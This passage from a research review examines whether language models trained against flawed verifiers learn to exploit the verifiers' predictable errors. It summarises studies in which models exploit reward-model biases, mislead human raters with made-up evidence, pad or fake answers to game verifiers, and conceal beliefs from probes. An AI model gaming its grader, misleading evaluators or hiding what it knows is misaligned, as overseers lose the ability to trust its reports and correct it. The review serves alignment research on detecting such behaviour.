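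The test cases were sorted by whether each model "knew" them, meaning that a copy of the model trained on correct labels gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

| | Weak supervisor knows | Weak supervisor doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model knows** | Losses should be rare, and the supervisor could notice them | **Losses should come here last** |
| **Strong model doesn't know** | Losses are likely, and the supervisor could notice them | Losses should come here first |

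The *deception score* measures how much of the damage falls in the top right cell:

deception score = (losses on cases that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't) / (all losses)

If the second goal spoiled 200 answers and 60 of them were in that cell, the score would be 0.3.

With four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models, the scores were around 0.2 or higher in both versions, and some passed 0.5, especially when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores were higher when the strong model was more capable and lower when the supervisor was more capable. In these tests the models rated pairs of replies. Yang and colleagues then trained models with two common methods that adjust what a model itself tends to write, added Mistral-7B and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. Each result comes from a single training run.

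A deception score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Yang and colleagues count any score above zero as deception, but if 30% of the cases were in the top right cell, losses scattered at random would produce a score of about 0.3. They compared the score with the cell's share of cases when the largest GPT-2 was the supervisor. As the strong model improved, the score grew faster than that share, particularly in the explicit version. The cell's growth therefore explains some of the rise in the score, but apparently not all of it.

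A simpler explanation for the rest is that a second goal changes the answers on which weak labels have left the student nearly undecided. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal electricity. The strong model trained on correct labels gave the harmless reply a probability of 0.99, so the case counts as known. The student, a copy trained on weak labels, gave it only 0.53, so a modest push was enough to change its preference, and adding the helpfulness data lowered the probability to 0.30. Weak labels are least reliable where the supervisor is ignorant, so near-ties should be most common there, and those answers should be the first to change. This would not require the student to have any sense of what its supervisor knows.

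Yang and colleagues lean toward thinking that strong models detect the limits of the supervisor's knowledge. Their best evidence is that scores stayed high when they removed every wrong or low-confidence label. But this filter leaves the student with no training on cases the supervisor finds hard, so the student could still have low confidence in its answers to them. A fairer test would compare losses among answers in which the student had equal confidence before the second goal was introduced.

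Yang and colleagues also tested for deception without a conflicting goal, by comparing a student trained on weak labels with one trained on correct labels. Again, many of the errors concerned things the strong model knew and the weak model did not, and the share of such errors increased with the gap between the models. They concede that wrong labels could explain part of the result. As the student becomes more capable, more of the supervisor's mistakes concern things the student knows, so a student that merely copies those mistakes will get a higher deception score. Their main results use conflicting goals because they could not separate copying from more active deception in this test.

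"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what they measured, and "errors in the supervisor's blind spot" would be more accurate. Deception usually means leading someone to believe something false, often for a purpose. These students chose between two replies, and nobody measured what the supervisor came to believe or whether a student represented the supervisor's beliefs. Their errors aren't conformity either, since the second goal pulled students away from the supervisor's labels.

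The optimists can also say that the conflict produced the result, and in the explicit version the researchers rewarded harmful choices outright. That reply is weaker against the implicit version, because developers do train models for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Fact-checking rewards often come with a second goal, such as relevance or detail. A policy under both pressures might keep its checkable claims accurate and embellish what the documents don't cover, for instance by inventing a colorful toll-keeper. In a planted-fact experiment, false details would then cluster around silent facts. In a small pilot, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to admit that they couldn't answer unanswerable questions, with helpfulness as the competing goal, and again found losses in the blind spot.

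### A model that knew its grader's weaknesses

In a study at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately built a model that pursues whatever its grader rewards. They wanted a test case for researchers who look for hidden goals, but the training itself bears directly on conformity. They invented an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 systematic errors in reward models. According to this study, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even where chocolate doesn't belong, and mark down discussions of the environment that mention climate change. The training of Claude 3.5 Haiku had three stages:

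1. The model read about 520,000 synthetic documents about the study. The invented background made clear that users dislike these behaviors. On a multiple-choice test of the material, the average probability of a correct answer was 90%, compared with 42% for the original model.
2. It trained on about 74,000 sample answers, many of which exploited one or more of 47 of the errors. The researchers filtered out answers to which any of the other five errors could have applied.
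3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting the 47.

They then counted how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

| | 47 rewarded errors (%) | 5 held-out errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23 | 17 |
| After the documents | 21 | 20 |
| After the sample answers | 33 | 34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 45 |

Reading about the errors had little effect on its own. Once training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them, it began to exploit the five held-out errors as well. A model that skipped the documents but had the rest of the training reached only 20% on the held-out errors, so the increase depended on what the model had learned from the documents. Holding out two other sets of five errors gave similar results. The final model also responded to errors it first encountered in a news article in the prompt, and did so more when the article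 attributed the preference to reward models than to groups such as mathematicians.

This experiment planted knowledge about the verifier in the model. It did not teach the model a fact about the world and then penalize it for stating that fact. The equivalent for the Tarn Bridge would be a document explaining that fact-checkers rely on an encyclopedia that gives the year as 1935. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the general rule "do what the grader rewards" and apply it to cases that never affected its reward, if it has read about the grader.

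The full experiment would be closer to the one at Anthropic if the planted documents described how the verifier works, and not just which date encyclopedias give. An experimenter could train one copy of the policy on documents that name the verifier's source and another on documents that don't. Comparing the two copies would show how much of the conformity depends on being told the source.

Optimists have a strong reply, which is that the researchers set out to produce this behavior. The model that wrote the sample answers was instructed to maximize its reward-model score. The simulated reward did not include answer quality, so exploiting errors was nearly the only way to raise it. A fact-checker mostly rewards claims that are both true and supported, and nearly all of that evidence is consistent with honest reporting. Many of the exploits were also matters of style rather than lies, such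 as putting chocolate in a recipe. However, leaving climate change out of an answer about the environment is closer to omitting a silent fact.

The held-out errors may not have been fully excluded from training either. Marks and colleagues found a few sample answers that had slipped through the filter. When they trained with reinforcement learning alone, exploitation of the five errors still rose, so the leak wasn't necessary for the effect. But they didn't filter answers during reinforcement learning, so an answer that exploited both a rewarded error and a held-out one would have reinforced both. They think it more likely that the model had linked all the errors as things that reward models rate highly.

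How far the result applies to ordinary training depends on what models' training data contains about their graders. Developers publish papers on fact-checking rewards, often naming the source of evidence, and later models may train on those papers. The papers would give a model less information, and less consistent information, than half a million documents on one invented study.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

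Unlike the experiments with weak models and simulated rewards, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people. It measured whether they become worse at judging a model's answers after the model has been trained for approval. On questions about QuALITY stories, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model built on people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a reward model built on general chat preferences. A second 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

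Afterward, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. A false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted.

| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
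| Evaluators' error rate, before → after (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False positive rate, before → after (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to errors. The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

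Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which corresponds to the answer-key arm of a planted-fact experiment. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for the story experiments and found that the reward model never received the story. The policy received only the opening, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they retrained with the general reward, gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiments, it had stayed near 50%.

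When Chandna and colleagues removed the full stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the original result also depended on the older model or on the prompts. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of its problem descriptions had also been cut short. Wen, Zhong and colleagues replied that the reward model lacked the full stories by design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either.

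That answer is reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, which needs a supervisor who lacks the facts. But the policy lacked them too, which is a larger problem. A model that has not read the relevant part of a story has no knowledge to withhold, so when it invents a quotation it is bluffing. In the replication, the reward model could read the story, so the supervisor no longer lacked the facts.

| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the story |
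|---|---|---|
| **Policy with the opening only** | Original study: accuracy flat, more errors accepted | Not tested |
| **Policy with the full story** | **Not tested** | Replication: accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

Optimists can add that the evaluators had only three minutes for a whole story. Even before training, they misjudged more than 40% of the answers, while guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. Evaluators with an hour and a way to search the text might have been much harder to mislead.

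Only the untested combination in the bottom left cell resembles a policy with silent facts. Testing it requires no planted documents, because the story contains the facts and the published answers can serve as the answer key. The policy should first learn to answer well from the full story, then train against a reward model that has never seen the story. If accuracy fell while the reward rose, the policy would be replacing answers it had been able to get right with wrong ones that the reward model scores higher, as the pessimists expect.

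## Whether the verifier's errors are random or predictable

Optimists and pessimists both expect a verifier to reject some true claims and accept some false ones, but they disagree about how those errors affect the policy over thousands of training steps. If the errors are random, the policy can't predict which true claims will be rejected, so its best strategy is still to report what it knows. But the policy can learn errors that follow a pattern, and then get more reward by making claims that fit the pattern.

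In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky states the pessimists' view that people who rate a model's answers make predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors. Optimists can reply that models often learn well from noisy labels, but whether they do depends on the kind of noise.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's errors *random* if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or the particular answer. A missing fact causes systematic errors. For the Tarn Bridge, the verifier will reject 1930 every time the policy writes it, so repeating the check won't average out the mistake.

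### One error rate, two results

Suppose two verifiers each check a policy's answers to the same 1,000 questions, 100 of which ask when a bridge opened, and each accepted answer earns one point. The first verifier gets each verdict wrong at random with 10% probability. The second makes no mistakes on the other 900 questions, but its encyclopedia has the wrong year for all 100 bridges. The policy knows every right answer and the year the encyclopedia gives for each bridge.

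| What the policy does | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, errors on bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gives the encyclopedia's year for bridges and the true answer otherwise | 0.82 | 1.00 |

An honest policy earns 0.90 from either verifier, so you couldn't tell from its average reward which one was in use. Switching to the encyclopedia's years lowers the policy's reward if the verifier's errors are random, but raises it to a perfect score if the errors are on bridges.

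Silent facts work similarly under the strict rule. If errors are random, every true claim has a 90% chance of support, so adding a fourth true claim to an answer leaves the expected share of supported claims at 90%. If the verifier lacks information only about toll-keepers, adding Mara Quist's name as the fourth claim lowers the share from 100% to 75%.

A common summary of verifier accuracy, called *J*, hides this difference:

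J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random errors and predicts that training improves accuracy whenever J is above 0, though more slowly as J gets smaller. It predicts that accuracy drifts when J is 0 and falls when J is below 0. The verifier with random errors has a J of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. The other verifier has a J of 1 on most questions and −1 on questions about bridges, if the wrong answer in each case is the encyclopedia's. Its average J is also 0.8, but its reward makes the policy less accurate on bridges.

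For Mara Quist, J is 0 under both the strict and the lenient rule, because the verifier treats her name and an invented one the same. The analysis by Rad and colleagues gives the optimists some support here, since it suggests that a policy with a J of 0 should end up at its original accuracy if training also penalizes drift from the original model. But the analysis compares only right and wrong answers, leaving out the option of saying nothing, which earns more reward under the strict rule.

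Whether an error is predictable also depends on what the policy knows. If the 100 wrong pages covered unrelated subjects, a policy that had never read the encyclopedia could only learn its mistakes one by one, while a policy that had read it could apply the single rule "give the encyclopedia's answer" to all of them. In a related result, Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for simple linear models, the value of a weak supervisor depends on which of its errors the student learns. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does worse in the case where it can represent the supervisors' largest error. Large language models can represent very complicated patterns, so limits on what they can represent may give them little protection from a supervisor's errors. Burns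 and colleagues likewise expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating human supervisors.

### What controlled tests found

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of math questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In programming, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, raised the rates of random wrong acceptances and random wrong rejections from 5% to 30% each, and the best test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869.

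This tolerance has limits. A Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed time or penalizes drift from the original model.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on sums of long decimals, where a program can compute the right answers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true when the verifier rejected right answers in a particular format, because the policy switched to another format. When the verifier rejected everything in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

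Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did lasting harm. In some runs the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, because the policy could get full reward without improving at arithmetic. With "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, as the policy learned to write something resembling code and then make up the output. A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much harm it did. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it wrongly accepted fewer answers at first.

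A silent fact leads to wrong rejections under the strict rule and wrong acceptances under the lenient one, while a conflicting fact leads to both. Conflicting facts are the most worrying case, because the verifier rewards a specific false answer that the policy can easily write. The mild effect of wrong rejections in the arithmetic experiments is less reassuring for silent facts. In those experiments, the policy could give the same right answer in another form, but documents that don't mention Mara Quist can't support an answer that names her, however the policy words it. Egashira and colleagues point out that a verifier that rejects every answer in some domain gives the policy no useful signal there, but the strict rule does give the policy a signal to leave the claim out.

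Policies don't exploit every predictable error, however. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on programming problems whose tests passed some incorrect programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the share of undeserved reward did not grow during training. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that could have been identified beforehand by inspecting the tests. The policies apparently found no general method for writing bugs that the tests would miss. A policy trained on the verifier's encyclopedia may find it easier to learn which false claims the verifier will miss.

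Whether errors are random or patterned also seems to matter for monitors that detect reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors did better in training than real monitors of similar accuracy.

### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

Outside mathematics and programming, researchers can rarely compute the true quality of an answer, so they can't measure exactly how far a verifier misleads the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, created a task that avoids this problem. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, which gives 124,416 possible cases, few enough for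 a program to check them all.

The program finds the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features. An explanation gets a perfect score if it cites one of these sets and nothing irrelevant. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against this exact verifier, and then against seven types of faulty verifier. The exact verifier also scored every sample in the faulty runs, but its scores did not affect training.

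Before training, they also measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it picks the worse of two explanations. Where a table cell has two scores, they come from separate runs. The true score before training was 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.453 | 0.714 |
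| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether a needed feature is missing | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.080 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.351 | 0.641 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
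| Lacks one rule | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The verifier that tested only whether the cited features settled the decision was too lenient, because an explanation that cites every feature always passes. The policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first run, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

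Random misreading also did considerable damage. This seems to be weak evidence against the optimists, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features distorts about 80% of explanations, far more than a 10% error rate on whole verdicts would. When the chance was 5%, the final score was close to those from the exact verifier. Random errors average out only if they are rare enough for the amount of training.

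Damage generally increased with selection error, but for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly. In a second implementation, the verifier that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why the drop was smaller. They advise developers to choose a verifier that is too harsh over one that is too generous. That advice doesn't transfer directly to fact-checking, where a policy can often satisfy a harsh verifier by saying less.

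### The verifier with a missing rule

The verifier that lacked a rule is the closest match to one that lacks a fact, because the policy had information that the verifier did not. The policy's prompt contained all the rules, while the verifier used a copy with one rule deleted.

For one set of eight rules, deleting a single rule changed between 2.3% and 10.1% of decisions, depending on the rule. The selection error was low in every case, from 0.023 to 0.042, and it was 0.066 for the rule sets used in training. The two policies trained against the faulty verifier ended at 0.875 and 0.840, compared with an average of 0.871 for those trained against the exact one. Repeating the experiment in the second implementation also showed no harm. By the end of the original runs, the faulty verifier was scoring explanations more than 0.3 below their true value, but the policies still explained decisions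 well.

This is encouraging for the optimists, but a missing rule probably does less harm than a missing fact, because the training algorithm compares eight explanations of the same case and a penalty that applies to all eight cancels out. When deleting the rule makes the verifier predict "allow" instead of "block", most of the penalty should cancel, because the prompt states the decision and nearly every explanation repeats it. Eight answers about the Tarn Bridge could differ more. Some might give 1930, some 1935 and some no year, and the verifier would rank the honest ones last.

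The average score could also hide a drop limited to cases where the missing rule matters. If the rule mattered in 10% of the test cases and the policy's score on those cases fell by 0.3, the overall score would drop by only 0.03, less than the difference between the two runs with the exact verifier. The test also used new rule sets, so a habit of ignoring one rule would show up only if it carried over to them. Scoring the cases that depend on the missing rule separately would give a better comparison with missing facts, and the exact verifier makes that easy.

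### A weaker and a stronger judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested whether using a more capable verifier avoids patterned errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions using *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each question. In some runs GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met, and in others the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B did. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but had no effect on training.

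Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medical (%) | 82.9 | 92.1 |
| Agreement with panel before training, science (%) | 75.8 | 92.1 |
| New credits rejected by panel, medical (%) | 39 → 65 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
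| New credits rejected by panel, science (%) | 63 → 75 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Part of the increase under the weaker verifier could occur even if its error rate stays the same, because mistakes will account for more of a policy's new credits as it runs out of real improvements to make. But the weaker verifier's reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, and random errors at a constant rate would not produce that. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended.

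The two verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A second verifier of the same sort might therefore miss many of the same errors.

A better verifier did not guarantee better answers either. When the panel models judged medical answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger verifier on 78.4% of questions. They also rated the trained model's factual correctness 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

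### From rubrics and rules to factual claims

The rubric results carry over best to reading mistakes. A fact-checker could also accept a false claim because a passage covers the right topic. Splitting answers into single claims should prevent many errors where a verifier gives credit for meeting half a criterion. The incentive to write longer answers carries over less well, because a strict fact-checker penalizes extra claims it can't support.

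A more capable reader does not solve the separate problem of missing facts. A weak reader might sometimes overlook the date on the encyclopedia page and accept 1930, while a perfect reader would reject it every time. Improving the language model without adding documents can therefore make errors about missing facts more predictable.

Reading errors can also make a lenient fact-checker behave like a strict one. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopedia, includes the rule that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Without that rule, a naive judge treats documents that don't mention a claim as refuting it. It would penalize Mara Quist's name even under a rule meant to spare facts the documents don't mention, and it would make this mistake mainly on such facts.

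A low error rate on ordinary questions offers limited protection, because training can change which claims the verifier has to check. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this problem for debates between two models judged by a human. The judge may be wrong about only a small fraction of normal questions, but trained debaters could steer the argument toward that fraction. A policy that writes long answers could similarly steer toward the verifier's errors, since it chooses which claims to include.

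The evidence on noise also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. One Qwen math model gained 21.4 points on a standard test even when its rewards were random, so good results with noisy rewards may partly reflect what such models had already learned.

The pessimists therefore have the stronger argument about facts that conflict with the verifier's source when the policy knows that source, and the optimists about gaps the policy can't foresee. Facts the source doesn't cover fall between these cases, because the outcome depends on whether the reward favors omitting them.

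A planted-fact experiment could separate these effects by using three verifiers with the same 10% error rate. The first would make random errors, the second would lack facts scattered across many subjects, and the third would lack every fact about one subject. After training, the experimenter would test the policy on facts that had not appeared in training. If the policy had learned only which subject to avoid, its honest answers should decline mainly under the third verifier. If it had learned to predict the verifier's source, it should give that source's answers to new conflicting facts after training with either the second or the third verifier.

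## Whether a correct answer is also an honest one

Even a complete record of the policy's answers would not settle the whole dispute. Suppose the policy learned that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1930 but answers 1935 after training. Pessimists would call this conformity. Optimists could reply that the policy has changed its mind, which would make 1935 an honest answer. If the policy still answers 1930, pessimists can object that it may only have learned that correct answers earn reward, especially if its grader had the answer key. The answer key can't settle either case, because it doesn't record what the policy believes.

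### A planted fact that is false

When a model has been trained to believe something false, the true answer and the honest one differ. One of the models trained by Slocum and colleagues had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. Suppose an experimenter trains this model further against a verifier that has ordinary cookbooks and correctly rejects 450°F. A truth reward would give 1 for the answer 350°F, while an honesty reward, if anyone could compute it, would give 1 for any answer that matches the model's belief.

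| Policy's answer | Policy's belief | Truth reward | Honesty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 450°F | 0 | 1 |
| 350°F | 450°F | 1 | 0 |
| 350°F | 350°F | 1 | 1 |
| 450°F | 350°F | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, the policy believes a cake should bake at 450°F, so the truth reward pushes it toward answering 350°F and the honesty reward toward 450°F. The truth reward treats a policy that has changed its belief the same as one that conceals it, because both answer 350°F. Both serve someone baking a cake equally well. But in work that the verifier doesn't check, such as code for a smart oven, the concealing policy might still set the temperature to 450°F.

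An experimenter could approximate the honesty reward by rewarding the planted answer, but only while the policy believes that answer. If the policy came to believe partway through training that the answer was 350°F instead, the same reward would teach it to lie.

Whether a reward can change a belief at all is uncertain. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that it can, because fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge rather than adding a removable filter over an unchanged core. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) offers some experimental support. Its models were trained only while playing an ordinary person talking with a counselor, but they still chose the trained belief more often than chance without that setting, in all 30 combinations of model and prompt. However, these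 were positive and negative beliefs tied to emotional reactions, which may not behave like a belief about a baking temperature.

Yue and Vance's experiment is evidence against this, because their policy still knew the former capitals that it refused to name. But a policy can learn to refuse without learning a different answer, and rewarding it thousands of times for answering 350°F seems more likely to overwrite what it believed.

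### Estimating belief apart from the graded answer

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic count a model as believing a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true across many contexts, so a single answer can't show that the model lied. The experimenter needs evidence of what the model believes from somewhere other than the answers the verifier graded.

The invented figures below show how such evidence could separate two policies that give the same graded answers.

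| Measurement (%) | Before training | Policy C after training | Policy D after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 450°F when asked directly | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Implies 450°F in answers to indirect questions | 80 | 70 | 18 |
| Uses 450°F when writing oven code | 80 | 75 | 15 |
| Probe classifies "cakes bake at 450°F" as true | 85 | 80 | 25 |

Policy C appears to be concealing its belief, while Policy D's belief appears to have changed. Measurements would rarely agree this well in a real experiment, and each kind has its own weakness.

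**Indirect questions** ask for something that follows from the fact. Sutradhar and Roger gave a model the false fact that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked how many meters above sea level Canada's capital is. A high figure suggests the model is using the fact, but a low one is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the belief and fail to connect it with the question. A verifier can also make this measure unreliable by grading such answers in training, as Sutradhar and Roger's reward may have done.

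Tasks that depend on the fact, such as writing oven code, are less like anything a fact-checker would grade. But a model's actions can differ from its statements for reasons other than concealment. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that long conversations and reading could change a model's stated beliefs without fully changing its actions, or change its actions without changing its stated beliefs. Wang and colleagues add that a model might have different beliefs in different contexts, with none of them being the "real" one. A policy that answers 350°F in conversation and writes 450°F in code might be lying in conversation, or it might hold both beliefs.

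Readings of internal activations don't depend on what the policy writes. Besides the linear probes already described, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they most promote. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared as the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model handled a false fact from its prompt. In the model trained to accept such facts, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts, and reinforcement learning did not bring them back. This suggests that the model wasn't internally marking the fact as false, although failing to find a few words is weaker evidence than finding a belief would be.

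Probes also work better on some models than on others. One team's probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on a Llama model. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same method scored 0.696, or 0.816 when the probe used only the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each answer. Verifier training could cause a similar loss of accuracy by changing the activations a probe uses, and the experimenter might mistake this loss for a change in the model's beliefs.

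Researchers can also ask the policy about itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several ways of detecting misbehavior such as sycophancy and lying under pressure in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the model a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Have a second model interpret its activations | 0.796 |
| Have a more capable model read the transcript | 0.828 |
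| Train the model for honesty, then ask | 0.864 |
| Train a separate "observer" role in the same model | 0.907 |

The observer learned to answer questions about the assistant, with its answers checked against what the assistant actually did. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so sharing parameters with the assistant seems to help. Sharing parameters is also a drawback here, because training the policy against a verifier would change the observer too. The observer also learned to describe behavior, which anyone can check, for example by seeing whether the model changes its answer under pressure. It couldn't be trained the same way to report the model's beliefs, because nobody has a list of them to train on.

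### Knowledge withheld by censored models

Some released models contain knowledge that training has suppressed, which makes them natural test cases. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models from Chinese developers that censor politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer questions on these subjects or make false claims, but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and used an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini, to compile an answer key of more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain.

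They then tried to recover the facts without supplying information about the censored subjects. One method trained the model on general examples of honesty. Another placed 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation. A third dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document containing the reply of an "unbiased AI". The table combines ten answers to each question and counts a fact as stated if the answers gave it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

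| Model and method | Stated (%) | Contradicted (%) | Never mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked normally | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, document continuation | 60.9 | 22.1 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty training | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked normally | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, truthful examples | 85.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked normally | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
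| DeepSeek-R1, truthful examples | 92.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The honesty training couldn't have taught the smaller Qwen model facts about Tiananmen Square, so the model must already have contained them. An experimenter who looked only at its normal answers would have concluded that it lacked nearly three quarters of the facts. A verifier-trained policy that no longer names Mara Quist could likewise still contain her name, and these methods can help test whether it does.

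A model can know what foreign newspapers report without believing it, and the document-continuation method elicits what someone else would say. Better evidence of belief comes from asking the censored models to judge their own answers, which the researchers presented as another model's work. Qwen3-32B classified 86.3% correctly, averaged over truthful and untruthful answers, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. A probe trained on unrelated statements reached 71.3% on Qwen3-32B and 82.7% on the smaller censored model.

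The wording of the question strongly affected the results. When the researchers asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had contained anything false, it answered yes after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. When they attributed the same answers to another model, it flagged 95.5% of the untruthful ones and 29.0% of the truthful ones. An experimenter who used only the first question would have misjudged the model's ability to recognize falsehoods.

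The study doesn't show how often training erases knowledge instead of suppressing it. Casademunt and colleagues selected questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely, and they preferred those it sometimes answered correctly to those it always refused. They also had no copies of the models from before the censorship. Facts that no method recovered may have been lost in training or never learned. Some of the methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than encouraging honesty, since training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful.

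### Anthropic's tests of honesty and lie detection

Wang and colleagues tried their honesty training and prompts on five kinds of dishonesty. Besides the cipher described earlier, these were:

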